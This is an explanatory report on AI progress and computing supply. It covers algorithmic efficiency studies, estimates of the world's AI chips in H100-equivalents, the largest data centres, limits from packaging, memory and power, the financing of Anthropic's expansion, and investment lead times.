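Better data may explain much of the gain in efficiency. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared changes in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model, with changes in training text. In 2019, the open collection OpenWebText had about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, collections such as UltraFineWeb covered far more of the internet, and trained filters selected the text that improved models most. The results suggest that better data contributed more than better model design, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered little.

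Gundlach and colleagues propose another explanation, that some methods save more compute in larger training runs. They began with a small transformer and changed one part of its design at a time, measuring how much compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the switch from an older kind of network called an LSTM, predicted a total factor of 21.7, but testing the changes together gave only 7.9 because the savings overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data and other improvements they didn't test brought the total to only about 76, whereas the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

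They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. The gap grows because the transformer's loss falls faster with compute. Suppose, for illustration, that each further improvement takes 10 times as much compute with a new method and 100 times as much with an old one. The new method's advantage then grows tenfold with each improvement, without any further invention.

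Extending these curves to a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or a factor of 2.1 a year since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the switch to Hoffmann's balance of text and model size contributes a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, or by a factor of 1.35 a year, more slowly than hardware did.

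The choice of comparison can determine whether efficiency appears to improve. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, which saves about half the compute at any scale. If developers keep training larger mixture-of-experts models without changing the method, efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

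The exact figures depend on a very long extrapolation, because the largest transformer tested had about 29 million parameters. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since few researchers have worked out how best to train LSTMs at larger sizes. The experiments also leave out RL and any method developed after 2023. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* still supports the general pattern. It estimates a 10- to 50-fold advantage for the transformer at large scale, and its own evidence suggests that some improvements help only in larger runs. If the pattern holds, developers with the most compute gain the most from new methods, and a shortage of compute would also slow measured progress in efficiency.

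### Cases where capability and compute diverge

Training compute is a poor way to rank models made with different methods. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 but appears to have used less training compute, according to an Epoch AI estimate. Better data, more RL and longer reasoning could explain the improvement, so this result doesn't show that extra compute is useless.

There appear to be no public outside estimates of training compute for the closed models of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can directly check how compute relates to capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has kept rising by about 14 to 16 points a year. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Steady growth in training compute could produce this rise, but so could slower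 growth in compute combined with faster gains in efficiency, and the index doesn't show which occurred.

A combined score also hides differences between kinds of work. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index but 164 on the software engineering version, below Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from April 2026, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, mainly because of reasoning models. Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and RL works well, so progress in other kinds of work may have sped up less.

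A jump in capability may also come from a jump in compute that outsiders can't see. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed that progress was speeding up. He warns that it was only one model, and that Anthropic may have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't repeat.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to some of the missing figures. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and published a report on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, Anthropic's version of the capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed about 80% of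 the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that figure very uncertain.

This is the best evidence that the pace of progress can change without a matching change in the growth of training compute. It doesn't show that progress would continue if training compute stopped growing, because METR ruled out only faster compute growth as the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises other reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

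### The compute hidden in efficiency gains

Efficiency gains depend on compute because developers find better methods by running experiments, which use chips. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. A common mistake is to treat the efficiency gain as independent of compute and assume it would stay threefold if chip supply stopped growing. Final training runs are also a minority of R&D spending on compute, so an estimate that counts only those runs leaves out most of the compute used to develop the models.

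Developers can't do all of this research with small experiments. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, says that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Other ideas would have seemed useless on a small model. RL for reasoning, for example, would probably have done little for GPT-2.

Efficiency figures can also leave out compute when a small model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. It looks more than 30 times as efficient, but it couldn't have existed without BERT, and training both models took 103% of BERT's compute.

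Using AI to assist research also takes compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. If those agents help find a better training method, the resulting efficiency gain depends partly on inference compute that estimates of training compute don't include.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer spends 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on experiments and finds a method that cuts a training run from 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁴. Measured by the final run alone, efficiency has risen tenfold. But each run saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the total savings exceed the compute used on experiments only after the fifth run. A competitor that copies the method saves compute from its first run because it doesn't have to repeat the experiments. Whether the developer could have found the method with fewer chips depends on how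 easily researchers can replace experiments with careful thought.

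## How much computing capacity exists and how fast it grows

How much compute a better method saves depends on how many chips developers have, so a forecast also needs an estimate of the number of chips. No public register lists them, and chipmakers rarely publish exactly how many they sell, so analysts estimate the world's AI compute mainly from the revenue chipmakers report.

### From revenue to H100-equivalents

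Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the calculation for Nvidia, the largest seller. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI chips and servers and uses the company's comments to investors to divide it among chip models. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. For the B200, a chip worth about 2.53 H100-equivalents, the figures for the first quarter of 2025 are roughly:

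$19.3 billion ÷ $37,000 per chip = 521,000 chips

521,000 chips × 2.53 = 1.3 million H100-equivalents

The price per chip is hard to estimate because customers buy most of these chips in racks of 72, along with cables and other parts. Epoch AI allows for a price between $33,000 and $42,000. The same revenue would mean 585,000 chips at the lower price or 460,000 at the higher one.

Nvidia has published one set of figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's model. By October 2025, Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the B200's, excluding sales to China. The model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is about 7% too low in H100-equivalents because it undercounts the newer chips, which are more powerful.

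Estimates for other chipmakers are less reliable. After Amazon disclosed in early 2026 how many Trainium2 chips it had deployed, Epoch AI cut its estimate from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog*. A Trainium2 chip is about two thirds as fast as an H100, so the correction removed roughly 0.7 million H100-equivalents. An earlier revision raised the estimated total computing power of Google's TPUs by 36% but their estimated number by only 5%, because Google had probably switched to newer models sooner than Epoch AI had assumed.

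Epoch AI estimates that the chipmakers it tracks had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounts for over 13 million of these.

### Chips sold and chips running

Chips can't run until they are installed in a data centre with power and cooling. If installation takes three months, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100-equivalents. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running.

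In May 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months, and later that year it reported one of only weeks. The full delay after a recorded sale can be longer, because Nvidia may record the sale when a server manufacturer takes the chip, before any data centre receives it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters, most likely about one quarter.

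Such short delays matter because the total grows so fast. If it triples each year, a three-month delay leaves 24% of all chips ever sold not yet running, and a six-month delay leaves 42%. A constant delay lowers the amount of working compute but doesn't change its growth rate.

### The stock and the yearly additions

The stock of compute is everything available at one moment, and additions are what chipmakers sell during a quarter or a year. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies that chipmakers sold about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that year.

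Published reports often confuse growth in total computing capacity with growth in quarterly additions. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), a doubling every seven months. Epoch AI described the earlier figure as growth in "total available computing capacity", but it also comes from a line fitted to quarterly sales, so both rates describe additions.

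The two estimates differ mainly because they cover different years. Additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia began selling the H100 in large numbers after the release of ChatGPT. Only the earlier estimate includes that surge.

Gaps in the data may also have raised the earlier rate a little. Epoch AI's figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin in 2024, and these companies supplied about 25% of the compute it counted in the first quarter of that year. Part of the apparent jump in sales at that point therefore comes from wider coverage, though Epoch AI thinks the effect on the growth rate is small.

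The choice of rate matters for long forecasts, since over four years additions would grow 39-fold at the newer rate and 119-fold at the earlier one. The newer rate is the better starting point for forecasting sales, because a surge like that of 2023 may not happen again. The newer rate could still be too high or too low. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

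To estimate how much compute the world can use, we need to add up chip sales. The table does this for two cases, in millions of H100-equivalents. In the first, sales grow 2.5-fold a year from their 2025 level, and in the second they stay at that level.

| End of year | Total sold, growing sales | Growth over the year | Total sold, flat sales | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 3.0 times | 20 | 3.0 times |
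| 2026 | 53 | 2.7 times | 33 | 1.7 times |
| 2027 | 137 | 2.6 times | 47 | 1.4 times |
| 2028 | 345 | 2.5 times | 60 | 1.3 times |

In the first case, the stock's growth rate gradually falls to that of sales. By the end of 2026, chipmakers would have sold about 53 million H100-equivalents, and about 33 to 42 million of them would be running, assuming the same delays as before. These are extrapolations, and actual sales in 2026 could differ considerably.

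Neither case subtracts chips that wear out or are switched off by their owners. The omission makes little difference while sales grow quickly, because most chips are less than two years old. If sales stayed flat for several years, retirements would offset a growing share of each year's additions.

Growth over a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. At that rate, the computing power shipped per quarter would grow 16-fold in a year. The actual figure was about 2.5 times Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter of 2025. The number of chips shipped had barely changed, so nearly all of that year's growth came from more powerful chips.

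### The largest data centres

Some training runs need many chips in one place, so the size of the largest data centre can matter more for them than the world's total capacity. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site in Nebraska to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026.

The largest site at the end of 2025 was Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% or 4% of the world's working compute. By the time it reached about 700,000 H100-equivalents, it had 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and had cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI.

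Companies plan much larger sites. Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. That would be a doubling about every eight months from the May 2026 record, slightly slower than the recent trend. However, construction may fall behind schedule.

### What a count of operations leaves out

H100-equivalents measure how fast chips can do arithmetic under ideal conditions, but running a language model also takes memory. As an agent works, the system stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed to avoid recomputing them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, notes that long conversations strain a chip's fast memory and force operators to move some of these results to slower memory.

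A count of operations does not measure differences in memory. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's H200 as one H100-equivalent, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. An operator could fit more long tasks on the H200.

Tests of real workloads can give very different results from counts of H100-equivalents. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware, replays recorded work by coding agents to measure how many agents a system can serve at once without falling below a minimum speed. Nvidia's own figures, reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, are 57.5 simultaneous agents per chip for its GB300 system and 1.4 for the H200. The ratio is 41, although the GB300 counts as only about 2.5 H100-equivalents. Nvidia chose which results to publish, and the minimum speed can exaggerate the gap because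 a chip that barely reaches it can serve very few agents.

Epoch AI has made a similar comparison for the world's chips. It combines chip sales with its Inference Performance Index, which rates how well hardware runs trained models, to estimate how much agent work the chips could do. In its November 2026 figures, given earlier, this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold, so the agent work possible per H100-equivalent rose by about 77%. The capacity estimate is for fully used chips, so it doesn't measure how many agents were actually running.

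The agent index is the better guide to how many coding agents the world could run. H100-equivalents are better for training, because the scaling laws described earlier relate a model's loss to the number of operations. Neither measure fits every job, and the capacity a job needs also depends on the model. In tests by Epoch AI, the wait for the first token of an answer grew with the square of the context length (the number of tokens the model takes into account) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but almost in proportion to it for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Long tasks may therefore need much more computing capacity with some models than with others.

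### Who uses the compute

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They rent much of it out and use some for purposes such as choosing the posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI separately estimates how much compute the leading AI developers use. The table compares its estimates for December 2025 with the two figures for working compute worldwide.

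| Developer | Million H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 | – | 38% | 51% |

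If installation takes two quarters, the five may have used slightly more than half of the total. Part of the rest went to other companies' language models, to recommendation systems, and to models for images, video and biology.

The estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity is among the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the power needs of the chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing, is 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the first.

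Epoch AI bases its estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using Amazon's and Google's chips. OpenAI also had a reason to influence how investors saw its rival, so Epoch AI gives the figure a wide margin of error.

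Another reason the figures for DeepMind and Meta are uncertain is that their parent companies don't publish how they divide chips between AI research and the rest of the business.

### How long the leaders can outgrow the world

OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, or about fourfold a year, while the world's total compute tripled in 2025. A developer can grow faster than the total only by increasing its share of it, which it can't do indefinitely.

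In the earlier example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's triples. After t years:

their share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The table also shows what share of the world's new chips the two would need over the following year. They would add three times as many chips as they now have, while the world adds twice as many as it now has, so their share of new chips must be one and a half times their share of existing chips.

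| Years from the start | Share of the stock | Share of new chips needed in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 27% | 40% |
| 2 | 36% | 53% |
| 3 | 47% | 71% |
| 4 | 63% | 95% |
| 5 | 84% | 126% |

In the fifth year, the two developers would need almost every new chip in the world. In the sixth, they could keep quadrupling their computing capacity only by also taking over chips that others were using, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1. Long-term contracts already cover much of the existing capacity, so this would be difficult and expensive.

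The timing depends heavily on the growth rates. If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, the two developers pass 80% after about three years instead of almost five. If their own growth also slows to threefold, they take between seven and eight years. It is unclear from recent figures which case is more likely. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Each dollar buys more compute as chips improve, but shortages can raise prices and cancel part of that gain.

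Once the two developers have taken most of the available compute, either their growth must slow to the world's rate or the world's supply must grow faster to match. According to Epoch AI, continued fourfold growth would then require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from a level already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Whether supply could grow this fast depends on chipmakers, power companies and investors.

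The calculation gives no reason to expect AI progress to stop when the developers reach that point, and Epoch AI explicitly rejects the idea of a "wall" in 2029. Even if chip sales stayed at their 2025 level, the total number of H100-equivalents sold would rise from 20 million to 60 million in three years. If spending stayed flat instead, the total would grow somewhat faster because chips would keep improving. Developers could also use better methods to train new models on the compute they already had.

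## Forecasting supply from chips, memory, power, money and lead times

A forecaster who extends past chip sales into the future assumes that nothing needed to make or run the chips will fall short. To test this assumption, the forecaster estimates each input separately, including factory capacity, memory, electricity and money, and converts every estimate to the same unit, such as the largest training run it would allow. The lowest result is the limit on supply.

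The next step is to estimate how quickly spending can raise the limit on supply. Suppose that by 2028 factories can make 6 million chips and power companies can supply enough electricity for 10 million. Chip production is then the limit, so another power station would not increase the number of chips in use. If new factory equipment takes two years to arrive and start working, ordering it in 2027 would be too late to raise the limit for 2028. Ordering it in 2026 could raise the limit, but only to 10 million chips, because there would not be enough power for more.

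The more inputs new computing capacity needs, the more likely it is that at least one will fall short. If each of four inputs independently has an 80% chance of being sufficient, the chance that all four are sufficient is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. But inputs usually succeed or fail together, because companies pay for both chips and power stations during an investment boom, so the true chance is probably between 41% and 80%.

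### Epoch AI's 2024 study

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* used this method to estimate the largest training run that each of four inputs would allow by 2030. The largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate they would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, roughly 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4.

| Input | Largest training run in 2030, FLOP | Main source of uncertainty |
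|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Growth of US data centres |
| Chip manufacture | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Growth in packaging and memory |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Usefulness of images and video |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | How much text a model can process at once |

For power, the study started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs up to 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, coarser 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long:

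27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 MW, or about 6 gigawatts

To estimate the power available, the study assumed that US data centre capacity would grow by 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to about 90. Ordinary cloud computing and internet services would need 60 gigawatts of that, leaving 30 for AI. If the company with the most power had a third of the remaining 30 and used 80% of its share for one run, it would have about 8 gigawatts for the run, slightly more than it needed.

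This estimate is sensitive to the assumed growth rate of data centres because the power left for AI is a small difference between two large numbers. If data centres grew by 10% a year instead of 15%, only about 11 gigawatts would be left for AI, and the largest run would get 3. With 20% growth, the largest run would get about 16. The study allowed for this with a range of 2 to 45 gigawatts, and noted that cloud companies could also move power from other services to AI.

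The study forecast that factories would produce 30% to 100% more chips each year, and that each year's chips would be 44% faster than the last. In its median projection, a developer could devote about 100 million H100-equivalents to a single training run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A run in line with the trend would need only about 20 million.

The range for data is the widest because compute grows with the square of the number of tokens if a developer increases data and model size in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. The study estimated that developers would have between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens' worth of text, images and video. This 50-fold range in data becomes a range of more than a thousandfold in compute.

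Latency, the delay in each step of a computation, matters because a model must finish learning from one batch of text before it starts the next. If a developer trained a model in data centres across the United States, and synchronising them took 110 milliseconds per batch, the developer could process about 240 million batches in 300 days. At 60 million tokens per batch, that is enough text for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, so distance alone would not prevent a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

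Epoch AI concluded that industry could probably build enough capacity by 2030 for training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, limited first by power and then by chip manufacturing. It left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

### What changed in the 2025 forecast

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, lowered the expected size of the largest run to about 10²⁹ FLOP but raised the power it would need to about 10 gigawatts. The main reason is probably the length of training runs. The earlier study expected them to become three times as long, but by 2025 they seemed to have settled at around two months, because a developer that trains for too long misses out on newer methods and chips. Without that increase in length, the earlier study's formula gives 8.4 gigawatts for 10²⁹ FLOP.

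Neither forecast expected a shortage of data to stop growth before 2030. The 2024 study counted only data made by people, but the 2025 report also relied on data that models generate. Developers might use up public human-written text before 2027, but they can have models generate more. DeepSeek's R1, for example, learned to reason from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions, which it expanded into trillions of tokens of its own attempts. Generating data this way relieves the shortage but requires more compute. The 2024 study estimated, very tentatively, that generating good training text would take about as much compute as training on it.

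The report's forecast growth in training runs is harder to sustain than its other trends. It has training runs growing 4 to 5 times a year while the world's AI chips grow only 2.3 times. The report's justification was that a leading run used just 2.5% of the world's capacity while it was running. At growth rates of 4.5 and 2.3, however, that share would reach about half by early 2030, above the 16% to 40% that the 2024 study estimated one developer could use. If the world's chips instead grow 2.6 times a year, close to the growing-sales case in the previous section, the share would be about 30%. The forecast therefore depends on chip supply continuing to grow at the faster rate.

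### Packaging, memory and logic

An advanced AI chip needs three main components. Logic dies do the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply them with data, and advanced packaging joins the two closely enough for data to move between them quickly. Nearly all of this packaging uses a process called CoWoS from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes most of the logic dies.

Packaging was the first major bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. AI companies can therefore get more logic dies quickly by outbidding phone and laptop makers for factory time. They can't get much more packaging this way because they already use nearly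 all of it, so someone has to build new capacity.

TSMC has expanded its CoWoS capacity faster than planned. In 2024 it was heading for about 34,000 wafers a month by the end of the year and planned 60% annual growth, which implies about 87,000 by the end of 2026. (A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once.) Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of over 106,000 wafers a month for 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reported market talk in July of at least 200,000 for 2027.

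Doubling the number of wafers may not double the number of chips, because newer chips take up more of each wafer. Nvidia's Blackwell combines two large logic dies with eight memory stacks, and testing it reportedly takes three to four times as long as testing the previous generation. Rubin, the next generation, may take up to seven times as long.

Packaging was still a binding constraint in 2026 despite this expansion. TSMC's chief executive told investors in July that capacity was very tight (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). A company that sells scarce capacity has a reason to advertise the scarcity, so TSMC's purchasing is stronger evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC stopped bargaining with its equipment suppliers and accepted existing prices to get machines sooner. Delivery times, previously three to six months, had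 lengthened to as many as eight, and by July TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated.

*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC's most advanced logic processes were in short supply, as was packaging. The 2024 study had forecast that the supply of logic wafers would have little effect on AI chip production before 2030. AI companies can still bid for other customers' share, but TSMC is reportedly considering surcharges of up to 25% for customers who want more than their original allocation.

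Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, up from 52% in early 2024. The increase could come from higher prices or from newer chips with more memory, so the percentage alone doesn't measure scarcity. Manufacturers had earlier expanded production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) largely by switching away from ordinary computer memory. Switching is quick, but it works only until makers of other devices bid up the price of ordinary memory or factories run out of lines to convert.

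### Power, grid connections and construction labour

Electricity is cheap relative to the chips that use it, so developers can pay a high price to get it sooner. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that building and running enough gas power capacity for one H100 would cost up to $6,000, compared with $30,000 for the chip. By 2030, power might cost 40% as much as the chips, because a dollar's worth of chips will use more electricity.

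Money has less effect on waiting times. Developers could build gas and solar plants in under two years, according to the 2024 study, but new generators in the US waited five years on average for a grid connection. Transmission lines took about ten years, and transformers up to two. Generating power on site avoids some of these waits. Carnegie Endowment (2026), from a US policy institute, describes grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition as increasingly limiting US construction.

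So far these obstacles have not stopped the largest projects. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that trend continues, the record would grow from about one gigawatt in 2026 to 10 gigawatts in mid-2029. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, so computation per watt at these sites has risen about 43% a year, faster than the 28% in the 2024 study.

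A developer can also spread a training run across several sites. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a plan for a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. *Our latest work* also lists a December 2025 article arguing that power is less of a bottleneck in the US than most people think.

Announced plans are weaker evidence than finished buildings. OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026 and was due to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. Its capacity would have to roughly triple each year, compared with about 2.3-fold annual growth for the record single site.

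Construction labour is harder to forecast, and neither of Epoch AI's 2030 forecasts includes a separate limit for it. Short build times suggest that the richest developers can find enough electricians and engineers. But they may be hiring these workers away from smaller projects, in which case the whole industry couldn't expand as fast as its largest sites. Build times across many ordinary sites and electricians' wages would be better indicators of the industry's labour supply.

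### Who pays for the capacity

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic financed a large expansion. When Anthropic announced plans in November 2025 to spend $50 billion on US computing infrastructure, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion in debt, mostly through companies set up only for this purpose.

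The larger part is a $34.5 billion loan for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A new company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can have the chips sold if Anthropic defaults. Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, has promised to cover part of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt, up to $29 billion.

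| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

The interest rates on A2 and B differ by 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's promise saves at most that much on A2, because part of the difference comes from A2's earlier repayment. The B loan shows that some investors will lend without a guarantee, but they supplied only 13% of the money.

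Five other companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings for Anthropic's use, and Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with this support, lenders charge 7.75% interest on the $3.2 billion borrowed for the Lake Mariner site in New York, perhaps because construction could run late.

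Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' compute. The evidence is good for projects of this size, particularly because investors agreed to much of the debt before Anthropic's revenue rose above $47 billion a year. It is weaker for the more than 20 gigawatts that Broadcom and its partners hope to finance by the end of 2028. At the same debt per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would require borrowing up to $690 billion for chips and $210 billion for buildings, about 18 times the debt in Anthropic's deals.

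The guarantors may also be weakest when lenders need them most, because a sharp fall in demand for AI could reduce Anthropic's revenue, the resale value of the chips and Broadcom's sales at the same time.

Large technology companies have so far paid for most of their data centres from their own income, but their spending is catching up with that income. Epoch AI compared capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with the cash their operations bring in. Spending was growing by 70% a year and cash by 23%, so spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point by June, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. These projections extrapolate past trends and leave out any extra income the new data centres may bring.

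According to The Next Web (2026), Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a single year, even though its operations brought in 30% more cash.

After the crossing point, companies can still spend more than they earn by drawing on savings, borrowing or selling shares. If the two trends continued, these sources would have to cover 28% of their capital spending one year later and 48% after two years. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, and Amazon has sold bonds. All five companies remain profitable, so money doesn't yet appear to limit supply. But supply now depends much more on the confidence of outside investors, which can change faster than a factory can be built.

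### Longer waits for larger investments

The delay between deciding to add capacity and using it, the lead time, grows with the size of the investment. In an article from September 2025, Epoch AI estimated the following lead times for a single AI developer:

| What the developer must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
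| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a chip factory substantially upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Lead times determine which parts of a forecast can still change. At the end of 2026, companies can still raise the supply of chips for 2028 by ordering equipment for existing factories. A new factory would probably not add to supply before 2031, however much they spent on it.

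The article argues that lead times will also slow growth. Investors don't know whether a cluster a thousand times larger would pay for itself, so they fund perhaps a tenfold increase and wait for the results before deciding on the next. Each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, so each round of results takes longer to arrive. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to around 2035.

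Most of that five-year delay comes from the assumption that investors wait for one data centre to earn money before ordering the next. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 tenfold increases, which would lengthen the lead time itself by only 1.8 years. The rest accumulates over successive rounds of waiting. If investors order sooner, much of the delay disappears.

Anthropic's lenders did roughly that, and its five data-centre projects are going ahead at the same time. Some projects have also moved faster than the article forecast. It gave a date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion data centre, but newer plans call for 3.7 million H100-equivalents there by early 2028. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year, and the slowdown has not yet appeared.

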